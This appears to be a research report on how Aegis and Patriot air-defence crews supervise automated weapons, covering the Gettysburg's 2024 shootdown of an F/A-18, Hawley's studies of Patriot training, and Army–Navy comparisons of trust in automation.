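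The crew ignored correct output from Aegis, which is disuse in the broad sense. Disuse usually reflects distrust, but nobody in Fogarty's account seems to have distrusted the system. The supervisor relied too heavily on one IFF reading. Rogers and his air adviser trusted their colleagues to report what the system showed. Rogers did not normally read his own console because he thought his operators were better trained to do so, and the adviser explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

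Poor display design is a better explanation of why nobody caught the false altitude. The captain could not tell from the large screens that the aircraft was climbing. The display design does not explain why the petty officer made the false report, and Crist criticised the adviser because the correct altitude was on the console in front of him. But no more than about 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and Crowe argued that officers in combat cannot double-check everything they hear. If the large screens had shown the altitude and its trend, the officers could have checked the report at a glance.

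Time's *blaming men not machines* reports that the first leaks from the investigation blamed the sailors. Fogarty's report rates Aegis's performance as "excellent". That is fair to the radar and the computers, but a system that measures altitude correctly is incomplete if it does not show it to the person deciding whether to fire. Crowe had concluded much the same after he and the Secretary of Defense tried a mock-up of the ship's consoles. He asked for "human engineering" of the displays, including an indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the Navy later set up a research programme on decisions under stress.

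### Two jets returning to the Truman

The Gettysburg commanded air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was fighting Houthi forces in the Red Sea. The Navy released a redacted report on the shootdown on 4 December 2025, and the details here come mainly from journalists and analysts who quote it.

On the evening of 21 December 2024, the group launched its first strikes on Houthi positions. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew had expected, and the ships and aircraft spent several hours defending themselves against drones and cruise missiles. By late evening, most of the aircraft had landed. According to Air Force Times, observers on the Gettysburg believed all of them had.

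Several aircraft were still in the air, including F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The operators labelled two of the jets "unknown". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis had been firing.

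The captain had very little time. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis that draws on the Navy's report, puts the detection of the two tracks at 23.23 GMT and the first launch about a minute later. Air Force Times puts the two launches between 23.25 and 23.26, when it was already early on 22 December in the Red Sea.

The first jet was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier for landing. Its crew saw the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon until it turned towards them. They ejected, and rescuers recovered both. About 40 seconds after the first launch, the Gettysburg fired at the second jet, five miles behind the first. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

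Officers on the carrier could have intervened. The strike group worked by "command by negation", under which a ship's captain acts on his own judgement unless a superior overrules him. Supervising a captain this way is much like supervising a weapon in automatic mode. Investigators found that the battle watch captain, who was following the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us" during that time.

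An order given after two minutes would have been too late to save either of the first two jets. To save the second, someone on the carrier would have had to understand what was happening and overrule the Gettysburg within about 40 seconds. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, so even an order that quick might have failed.

### Faults that the watch team did not know about

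The Gettysburg had three systems that could have shown the jets were friendly. The first was IFF, which now used Mode 5, an encrypted successor to Mode 4. The second was Link 16, a data link over which aircraft broadcast their position and identity. The third was Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. Shukla writes that the ship had known problems with all three.

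The watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. Mode 5 failed and was reset five more times in the last five hours, and the ship did not report these failures and resets to the strike group. Link 16 was down that evening from about 18.00 to just after 21.00. Watchstanders described IFF symbols that went stale, failed to appear or did not match the shared tracks.

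The Washington Times (2025) reports, however, that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new team did not know IFF was malfunctioning. Air Force Times reports that the investigators' explanation was "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

That belief changed what a missing reply meant. If a missile never answers an IFF query, then

share of silent tracks that are friendly = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p))

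where p is the share of such tracks that the crew would expect to be friendly before the query, and m is the share of friendly aircraft whose replies the ship misses. The table uses illustrative values.

| Expected to be friendly before the query | After no reply, if IFF misses 1% of friends | After no reply, if IFF misses half of friends |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 82% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

A team that expected jets on approach to the carrier, and thought its IFF was reliable, would take the lack of a reply as strong evidence of a missile. If the same team knew that IFF was missing half of all friendly replies, it would still think the track was probably a jet. But the Gettysburg's crew thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed. A team that believes this will expect a missile even if it knows that its IFF is poor (bottom row), so a warning about the equipment might not have been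 enough by itself.

Several things kept the crew from knowing the flying plan. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the Gettysburg's air-defence staff at the rehearsal for the strike. According to Shukla, the crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. When commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence that night, the captain was surprised and called his superiors to express concern.

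Software may have hidden some information from everyone on board. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, argued this in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an early 2025 essay based on unnamed sources. He wrote that the Aegis program that handles IFF arrived on the ship with serious faults the crew had not heard about. On the night of the shootdown, he wrote, it delayed IFF replies, the positions that aircraft broadcast over Link 16, and reports from electronic-warfare operators.

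In Eyer's account, one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. After the radar detected the jet again, the crew misidentified it as a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the system and he did not say it aloud. Eyer also explained that Aegis sends an IFF query before any launch and will not fire if the track returns a valid Mode 5 reply. If the software was delaying replies, that single fault had weakened both the crew's ability to identify the jet and the last safeguard against misidentification.

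The later official evidence supports part of this account. TWZ quotes the investigators as finding problems with IFF and with the position messages on Link 16. A senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault existed across the fleet, not just on cruisers. Navy officials put spending on Aegis software deficiencies since the shootdown, including the IFF fault, at more than $55 million. In December 2025 they said the repairs were still under way. They also announced 15 changes to training.

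There is less support for Eyer's claim that the Navy's engineers knew of the faults and did not tell the ship. He said they had known about the electronic-warfare problem since 2021. But the officer who briefed reporters said the Navy had "discovered" that the IFF fault was fleet-wide, which implies that nobody knew how widespread it was before the shootdown.

Either way, the crew could not have judged from the screen how far to trust the system. A track with no reply looks the same whether it is a missile, a jet with a broken transponder or a jet whose reply is stuck in the ship's own computer. Operators can learn to distrust equipment by seeing it fail, which they cannot do when its failures look like ordinary results. To know how far to trust it, they then depend on people away from the console, such as the engineers, the maintainers and the previous watch, to pass on what they know.

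Telling crews about every software fault would not help. Eyer accepted that every version of the software has faults, that most are trivial and that operators would not understand many of the obscure ones. A long list might lead a crew to ignore the serious entries or to doubt functions that work well. The Army's warning about "very long run times" before the Dhahran attack in 1991 failed because it gave no number of hours. A useful notice for the Gettysburg would have told operators how often IFF was missing friendly replies, what that looked like on the display and what to check instead.

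### The finding against the captain

The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators acknowledged the faulty equipment and the crew's poor proficiency, but said he could have understood and reduced both problems. They judged that the decision was neither responsible nor prudent, and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

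The ship's log is the best evidence for this finding. A captain could realise that a missing IFF reply meant little without knowing why replies were going missing. The strike group's standing orders required working IFF on every ship, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. If Eyer is right, two people in the captain's crew also had evidence that the jet was friendly.

In the captain's defence, he may not have known everything his crew knew. It is unclear from the published accounts how much anyone had told him about the last five IFF failures. He could have asked, and he could have made sure that each watch briefed the next, but he could not have corrected the fleet's software, given his crew more time with the carrier or put its air-defence staff into a rehearsal that the air wing ran without them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, a fleet commander who signed off on the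 investigation, admitted that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk.

The Navy's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that people did not press their doubts hard enough. It does not mention the equipment. Officials told reporters about the software on the day of the release, but anyone who read only the summary would think the crew had misused working equipment.

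The captain left his post in January 2025. Eyer said that the Navy had not formally removed the captain for cause, and the published report conceals the names and punishments of everyone involved.

The Vincennes lacked forceful backup as well. At 6.51 an officer who saw the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the warning. In the Gettysburg case, according to Eyer, someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly but did not persist. A large team gives a captain more chances to hear of an error, but a quietly voiced doubt is harder to notice among louder reports from people who are sure.

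The Pentagon cleared Rogers, who had accurate data aboard his ship, but the Navy found against the captain of the Gettysburg, who was working with failing equipment. On the 1988 shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon faulted one officer for not verifying the information he passed on. A covering memo to Fogarty's report also directed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure.

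The investigators used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers on the information "available to and used by" him, which included the false reports of a descent. The Navy's investigators judged the captain of the Gettysburg on everything available to him, whether or not it had reached him. By that standard, Rogers would have been harder to defend, because the correct altitude was on his adviser's console. By Fogarty's standard, the captain of the Gettysburg might well have been cleared, because his team told him that a missile was coming and he had about a minute to act.

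## Long-term studies of Patriot crews by Army researchers

Psychologists working for the U.S. Army studied Patriot crews in ordinary training and in tests, as well as after accidents. Their research began before the system entered service, and John Hawley took part for most of its duration. He had been an air-defence officer in the early 1970s, then worked on Patriot for contractors of the Army Research Institute, which studies how soldiers learn and perform, and later joined the Army Research Laboratory. The studies appear to be the longest published observation of crews using one automated weapon. They cover at length how the Army trained and managed its crews, but include few measurements of how much the crews trusted the system.

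### Before Patriot entered service

The Army Research Institute began analysing the performance of Patriot operators in 1978. In *Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators*, Hawley, Howard and Martellaro (1982) described an attempt to score individual operators on a simulator of the Patriot cabin. The main score covered how well the operator held the defensive position, protected the assets on the ground and used the available resources. Further scores covered single tasks. They also worked out how to adjust each score for the difficulty of the scenario, since a busy sky is harder to manage. To reduce the need for soldiers in later experiments, they wrote a computer model of an operator whose response times depended on skill, stress and fatigue.

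The researchers expected human operators to do worse than the computer. They wrote that in automatic mode the computer followed firing doctrine exactly and made decisions in a "theoretically optimum" way, while operators were slower and made mistakes. The Army had nevertheless made semi-automatic mode the default for Patriot because it feared hitting friendly aircraft and generally distrusted automated systems.

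In 2017, Hawley recalled that the early studies supported the case against using automatic mode on aircraft, because its engagement logic was too brittle. In the 1982 report, however, the Army objects to automatic mode and the researchers' expectations favour it. Hawley may have been thinking of other studies, since he took part in a series of them, but his memory is the main evidence that the early studies found the logic brittle. The 1982 report does support his recollection that the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, so the Army must have changed its mind before it issued the 1987 manual.

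The project produced a method but very little data. Technical problems with the simulator prevented most of the planned scoring, and the operator model ran only in a preliminary version without realistic engagements. The Army therefore fielded Patriot without the operator measurements the project was meant to provide.

### The warning of 1992

After the 1991 Gulf War, Hawley was working on a command-and-control project for the air defenders at Fort Bliss. He had read the research on automation and thought the Army would run into problems if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. By his own account, he urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. He then wrote a paper that summarised the research and applied it to air defence. He did not publish it at the time, though the 2005 report by Hawley and colleagues has the same title.

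The closest public text from those years is Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, which covers work done between October 1992 and September 1993. Hawley criticised semi-automatic mode most sharply. Designers of earlier automated systems had sometimes required operators to write regular log entries, hoping to keep them aware of what the system was doing, but operators learned to fill in the log without thinking. Hawley saw little difference between those entries and the switches a Patriot operator pressed in response to the computer's decisions. He called this "perfunctory participation". If he was right, moving crews from automatic to semi-automatic mode would not by itself give them back control.

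As a remedy, he proposed letting crews divide the work with the computer more finely. For example, operators might identify some tracks themselves and leave the computer to engage them after that. In a mass attack, they could hand over more of the work. This would have given crews a way to influence engagements, which Hawley later found was missing from automatic mode.

Hawley was not sure it would work. He knew of no evidence that operators would choose a sensible division of labour, and switching between modes might make them lose track of which one they were in. He also cited an experiment by Adelman and colleagues, who gave people in a simulated air-defence task an expert system that directed them to the most important tracks. People with the aid had more time for those tracks but handled less critical ones worse than people without it. Hawley was building a simulator to investigate such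 questions, but the contract ended for lack of funds and he never ran the experiments.

In the 1994 text, a decade before the shootdowns, Hawley warned that operators of automated systems lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, and that the Army trained them much as it had trained operators of manual systems. The text never mentions friendly fire, so it cannot confirm the Army investigator's remark that the 1992 paper had predicted the events of 2003.

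### General Vane's question

In early 2004 Major General Vane asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied the question through the summer and autumn and briefed him that October.

The team found fault with Patriot's design as well as with the crews' reliance on it. According to Hawley, the design left operators with whatever tasks the system could not handle, a practice Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. Designers and testers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how the Army should train people for them. The team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers actually made the firing decisions, and that it reconsider how much expertise the job required.

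The first recommendation depends on what counts as a human decision. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, defined "positive human control" as a decision whether to shoot that results from conscious problem solving, not just acceptance of the system's advice. Air-defence systems had operated under a requirement for positive human control for years, but Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

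### Why an undertrained crew may add nothing

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that poor training turns a supervised weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". Even in semi-automatic mode, an operator's approval protects friendly aircraft only if the operator refuses wrong shots more often than right ones. That requires knowing how the software classifies tracks, what can mislead it and where to find other evidence. An operator without that knowledge has little to go on except the computer's recommendation, and will approve it if the Army has also taught them that the computer is right. The battery then fires at the same targets as in automatic mode, but slightly later.

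The conclusion holds only if the crew is both ignorant and trusting. An ignorant crew that distrusts the system may refuse to fire at anything, which is also dangerous but not really full automation. Echo Battery came close to this the day after it shot down Lieutenant White's jet, when its officers held fire on 15 apparent missiles. A poorly trained crew cannot tell right labels from wrong ones, and the unit's culture influences whether the crew accepts or rejects them.

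Hawley thinks the Army created both conditions after 1991, when it grew complacent after its apparent success against the Scuds and began using less experienced crews and giving them less training. He does not give figures for either change.

The training that remained was the wrong kind. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, quote the Army board of inquiry into the shootdowns, which criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". Units taught the air battle much as they taught soldiers to pack up, move and set up a battery. Drills suit that work because the steps are predictable, but in an air battle a crew can carry out every step correctly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. Crews who performed well in drills tended to believe they were ready for combat, and evaluators reinforced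 that belief by testing the same drills. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard".

Soldiers also left the console too soon. In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that it takes several years of full-time work just to become competent at such a job. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan caused some of the turnover, but much of it came from the Army's ordinary personnel system, which moved people on before they reached that level. Better courses would therefore have a limited effect unless the Army also kept soldiers in the job longer.

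### Crews in the 2006 test

The Army rewrote Patriot's software to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. It also tried adding a fire coordination center to the battalion's command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. Air-defence leaders had begun to doubt that two people in a van could still run an engagement. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the operational test of this version, then served as evaluators in the test.

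The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance goals. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not adequately prepare operators for the new software.

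The results are good evidence that new software and a larger command team had not solved the problem. They cannot show how much of the remaining problem was due to the crews because, as Hawley points out, testers cannot tell whether a poorly trained unit's errors come from the system or the people using it. The testers also rewrote many events to suit what the crews could manage, so the test may have been easier than planned. Hawley did not publish the number of friendly-fire errors or the number of opportunities for them.

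He gave a more specific explanation of why such findings led to so little change. When a test exposes an equipment fault, the programme manager has to produce a plan to correct it. The evaluators did not believe they had the authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training, so nobody had to respond to the problems they reported. The request to release the new software to units took little account of the human-performance problems.

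Around the end of the test, the officer who represented Patriot's users asked how specialists had studied the system's human factors for more than 20 years without noticing these problems. Hawley's team reviewed the available assessments and test reports from the mid-1980s onwards. Early evaluators concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. Later ones used much the same methods, although the operator's job had changed from running the system to supervising it. Operators who do not understand a new function cannot report what they are missing, so asking for their opinions was unlikely to reveal the problem. Test reports contained early signs of trouble, but officials usually classed them as training issues to fix later and left most of them unfixed. The finding is more credible because Hawley was criticising his own profession.

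### What the Army changed after 2003

Hawley considers the Army's most important change to be its acceptance that the system can be wrong. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees how to query the system to check a track's classification and identity. It included incidents like those of 2003 in training and added the Weapon Safe setting. As of 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

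The Army changed the length and quality of its training much less. It did not substantially lengthen its courses, and soldiers still left the console before they became proficient. Hawley's team tried a new kind of training with one unit, based on deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult cases chosen to extend their skills and receive feedback on each attempt. The Army then let units acquire the simulators but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

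Later tests suggested that the gap remained. The 2011 Armed Forces Journal article quotes Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who found that Patriot's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard called for. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

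Hawley and Mares had anticipated this limit ten years earlier, warning that adding copies of the 2003 incidents to training scenarios would not be enough because the next surprise might be different. A crew that has practised with a jet mislabelled as an anti-radiation missile may recognise the same mistake again without having learned to question labels in general. But Hawley gives no error rates for the later tests either, so crews may have caught more errors while still missing some.

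### Evidence from another team

*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) is a rare outside check, sponsored by the Army Research Institute and written without Hawley. The researchers interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, and watched nine training sessions and reviews. Each soldier sorted eight cards, each describing a possible problem, by how much the problem could harm a mission. The researchers then asked what caused each problem and what training might help.

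| Problem | Average score (8 = most harmful) |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine critical information into a picture of the situation | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
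| Doing two people's jobs at once | 2.8 |

Most soldiers ranked automation bias low. They said their training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply accept the system's advice on a firing decision. The reforms may have worked, but people who rely too much on a system may not know it, and the researchers did not test whether these soldiers could spot a wrong label. Warrant officers, the technical specialists of the Patriot force, worried about automation bias more than the others did. The groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison, but the difference is a reason not to treat the low average as proof that the problem had gone.

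The top-ranked problem fits Hawley's argument better. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment, where they had the time and the equipment. Certification had not taught them how to interpret Patriot's behaviour in unusual conditions. Drzymala and colleagues concluded that automation bias can come from this lack of knowledge, since an operator who does not know how a fault affects the display has no reason to doubt what it shows. The 15 operators they interviewed averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 for the trainers. That is consistent with Hawley's complaint about turnover, though the sample was not designed to represent the whole force.

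The study was not fully independent of his work, because the researchers chose the eight problems from earlier literature, including several of his reports, and then asked soldiers to rank them. The rankings can show which of those problems the soldiers thought were most serious, but not how often any occurred.

### The strain on Patriot units

Since then the Army has had to spread its crews more thinly. In July 2025, General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, called Patriot "our most stressed force element" (Trevithick, 2025, *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*). Fourteen of the Army's 15 deployable battalions were available, and one had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. The Army planned to add four more battalions.

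Long deployments could improve or worsen crews' judgement. They give soldiers time to study the system, which is how many of those interviewed in 2019 had learned it. But they also mean more of the 12- to 24-hour watches that Patriot operators typically work abroad, and experienced soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that crews can rely more on the automation as their vigilance fades. Four new battalions will need experienced operators and trainers, and the Army will probably have to take them from units that are already short of them. Patriot crews fought in the Gulf in 2026, but nobody appears to have published a study of how well they supervised the system there.

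### How far to rely on Hawley's account

Few outsiders could match Hawley's access. He read classified reports on the shootdowns, watched crews train and knew the people who ran the programme. But the reports from 2005 onwards, and the articles that followed, draw heavily on the same 2004 inquiry, the same 2006 test and the same reform efforts, so the evidence is narrower than the number of publications suggests. Hawley is also not always reliable on details. In his 2007 study, he wrote that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British investigators found that they had about a minute.

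Hawley's findings on training have the best support. The board of inquiry, the Army's evaluators, the Defense Science Board and the Pentagon's testing director all wanted better training or more expertise, though the board of inquiry's words are known publicly mainly through Hawley and his co-authors. The claim that crews trusted Patriot too much has weaker support. It rests largely on General Vane's impression, the team's interviews and observations, and what investigators learned about the culture of Patriot units. The team did not publish how often crews accepted a wrong label that testers had planted, or how often they rejected a right one. Without such figures, nobody can say how much crews' reliance on the system changed between 1991 and 2017.

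### Could a well-trained crew do the job?

Hawley grew less optimistic over time. In 2006 he and his colleagues wrote that better design and training could help the Army manage the risks of unreliable automation, but not eliminate them. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". His reasons were that vigilance fades and that simulators cannot fully prepare people for the extreme situations where intervention matters most.

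He describes Patriot as being on a "dangerous middle ground", a phrase he takes from the design researcher Donald Norman. The automation still needs human supervision, but people are not good enough at correcting it. He also borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", in which the parts of a complex system interact in unexpected ways and make some failures inevitable. On this view, better training might make friendly fire rarer but could not rule it out.

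Even so, Hawley does not want the Army to give up automatic fire. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that distrusts the system and intervenes too often. He and Mares had described the operator's task as walking a fine line between "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust".

The best reason to think that crews could learn to strike that balance comes from organisations that do dangerous, complex work with few serious failures. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study management, call them high-reliability organisations. Hawley's examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their members stay wary even when all seems well, pay attention to small details and try to catch errors before they grow. Hawley says that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He doubts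 that the Army could easily change this, because constant wariness is hard to sustain and some high-reliability organisations had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their parent institutions.

The comparison is imperfect because air traffic controllers and flight-deck crews handle real aircraft on every shift, so they get constant practice and soon find out about many of their mistakes. A Patriot crew may never fire in combat and seldom learns that a label was wrong. Submariners who monitor a reactor that rarely fails are a closer match. Their example suggests that an organisation can keep people ready for rare faults, but they do not have to decide within a minute whether an approaching object is a missile or a friendly jet.

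Still, these organisations employ people with the same limited attention as Patriot operators, so human limits alone cannot explain the failures Hawley saw. The Army had not given its crews the long tenure, difficult practice and regular feedback he recommended. Although their poor results are strong evidence against the training they received, they are only weak evidence that better training would fail. To test his more pessimistic view, the Army would have to train several crews to his standard, keep them together for years and count how many wrong labels they catch in scenarios they have never seen.

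## Comparisons between services and between air-defence systems

Comparing Aegis and Patriot crews is a rough test of whether crews' habits affect how they use automation, because Navy and Army crews have different habits but similar automation. If those habits matter, the two groups should trust their systems differently and make different mistakes.

### Similar machines, different habits

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), which a serving naval officer wrote at the Naval War College, recounts that the Pentagon considered merging the Army's and Navy's air-defence projects in the late 1960s but decided that a fully common system was impractical. The two services went on to develop their own training and doctrine.

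Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army came to favour the system's judgement, while the Navy came to favour the human's. The table sets out their evidence, with details of staffing and launch controls from Montgomery.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | A person approves an engagement before the ship fires |
| Staffing | Junior soldiers with limited experience | Several qualified officers and sailors help to identify a track |
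| Training | Rote drills that taught operators to trust the system | A 1991 manual that warned of IFF failures and stressed the watch team's responsibility |
| Launch control | Launchers on standby or ready | A keyed switch that can block every launch |

The Army's 2002 guidance based its default on the very short time a crew has once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. That reason does not apply to aircraft. The people who made the decision to fire also differed greatly in seniority. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, which describes the person who decided to fire at the Tornado as a 22-year-old second lieutenant "fresh out of training". On an Aegis ship, the captain makes that decision.

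The keyed switch, called the Fire Inhibit Switch, disables the ship's vertical launchers whatever the computer recommends. It resembles the standby setting that commanders used on Patriot launchers in 2003, and it could fail in the same way. If the software were in Auto-Special with a target already selected, turning the key to enable the launchers might in effect give the order to fire. But Montgomery writes that Navy crews also write a requirement for human approval into their doctrine statements. The switch is therefore a second barrier, whereas standby was the only barrier left on the night a Patriot battery shot down Lieutenant White.

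### Does the contrast hold up?

Kahn and colleagues use different kinds of evidence for the two services. Much of their evidence about the Army comes from people who examined it after fatal mistakes. For the Navy, they rely heavily on a training manual that was 33 years old when they wrote. Sailors may not have followed its advice to doubt their IFF equipment. The manual also called for training "until actions become almost second nature", which sounds much like the drills that an Army board criticised after the Patriot shootdowns.

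They cite the Vincennes as an example of the Navy's approach going wrong. They think its crew, trained to be sceptical of Aegis, failed to notice that the system had identified the airliner as civilian. Fogarty's investigation found no such identification, and no sign that the crew distrusted the system. Montgomery suggests that the passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on Aegis. They might have lived if someone had read the altitude off the console, but nothing in Fogarty's findings shows that an automatic mode would have prevented an attack on an aircraft that an operator had already labelled "assumed enemy".

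Montgomery also gives reasons for the Navy's caution that are unrelated to how much its crews trust the machine. A Patriot battery defends a place on the ground against a known and limited kind of threat. An Aegis ship may face many kinds of threat from any direction, often in peacetime and close to a rival such as China, where one mistaken launch could start a wider conflict. The Navy also holds a single captain responsible for every shot. Given these differences, two services that trusted their machines equally could reasonably choose different modes. The differences explain the Navy's choice better than the Army's, because Patriot crews faced many friendly aircraft in 2003.

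There have been too few accidents to show whether Patriot or Aegis crews are more prone to shooting down the wrong aircraft. Each system has two well-documented cases. If both services had the same number of opportunities for such a mistake and the accidents were independent, a two-two split would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with Patriot crews being anywhere from one-fourteenth to 14 times as prone to it as Aegis crews. The numbers of opportunities were probably not equal, and nobody has published a count of them.

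Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024, and the crew of the Gettysburg shot down an American jet the following month. The crew's mistake does not fit the view that the Navy is biased towards human judgement. A person made the decision, as Navy practice requires, but his team wrongly believed that its IFF and data link were working. Officers taught never to let the system fire on its own can still rely too heavily on its information about a track.

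The documents show that the two services chose different default modes and gave the decision to people of very different rank. Doctrine and manuals are weaker evidence of whether one service's crews trusted their system more than the other's did.

### What operators say about their systems

Montgomery interviewed combat-systems operators from Aegis ships. In her summary, she does not say how many she interviewed or what she asked, and she names only Commander Joe McGettigan, who had taught air defence at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers from 2016 to 2018. The operators told her that the decision to use lethal force belongs to the commanding officer. They also did not trust Aegis to perform well enough to fire on its own while people only supervised. Much of their doubt came from not understanding how the doctrine statements interact, and from knowing that weather and coastal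 clutter can make a radar show false contacts or miss real ones.

Only some of this is distrust. An officer could insist on the captain's authority even if the system never made a mistake. The doubts about doctrine and radar do concern reliability, and they are specific, as good calibration requires. Outsiders cannot check whether these doubts are proportionate, because the radar's error rate is classified. Montgomery suspects that the rate is high enough to explain the operators' lack of confidence, but this assumes that their confidence depends on the radar's performance, which is the point in question. She also thinks that operators expect Aegis to detect every real contact and no false ones, a standard no radar could meet.

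Aegis operators find the doctrine statements hard to follow, even though crews write these rules themselves. Before a deployment, crews prepare statements for the threats they expect to meet, and they are supposed to revise them when the ship moves to another region. Patriot soldiers in 2003, by contrast, loaded tables of settings that they knew little about. Writing rules should teach operators more than loading settings does. However, a track may meet the conditions of several rules at once, and operators who understand each rule may still not foresee the combined result.

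The Patriot soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed also considered poor understanding of the system their worst problem, and the researchers linked it to automation bias. Among Montgomery's operators, poor understanding seems to have led to distrust instead. If both accounts are right, the same gap in knowledge can lead crews to trust the system too much or too little, perhaps depending on what their service has taught them to expect. What the crews said gives some support to Kahn and colleagues, but it comes from two small sets of interviews with different questions.

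A larger Navy survey, reported in Carter-Trahan's (2009) Naval Postgraduate School thesis *An examination of the human factors attitudes and knowledge*, collected 116 responses from surface warfare officers. A 36-item questionnaire, based on one that naval aviation used for cockpit management, measured their attitudes to the human factors that matter for safety, and ten multiple-choice questions tested their knowledge of these factors. Neither attitudes nor knowledge varied detectably with the type of ship on which an officer had last served, and only knowledge varied with experience.

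Carter-Trahan's summary of the results does not mention Aegis or trust in automation, so the survey should not be cited as a measure of either. The survey's more useful result is that officers who had taken Bridge Resource Management, the Navy's human-factors course, did not differ detectably in attitudes or knowledge from those who had not. A service that hopes to improve its crews' judgement with a course therefore has reason to test whether the course has any effect.

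None of these researchers measured the same crew's trust twice. Hawley's team watched one Patriot unit for months but published no trust scores. A single interview or survey cannot show whether a crew's trust falls after a false track or gradually rises over months in which nothing goes wrong.

### A catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts looked beyond the United States in a study published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They are political scientists who favour a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons. They argue that decades of added automation have left air-defence crews with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex", and that states have come to accept this without openly deciding to.

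They were partly responding to their allies at the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants such a treaty. The Campaign had suggested that systems like Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun were acceptable because they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them.

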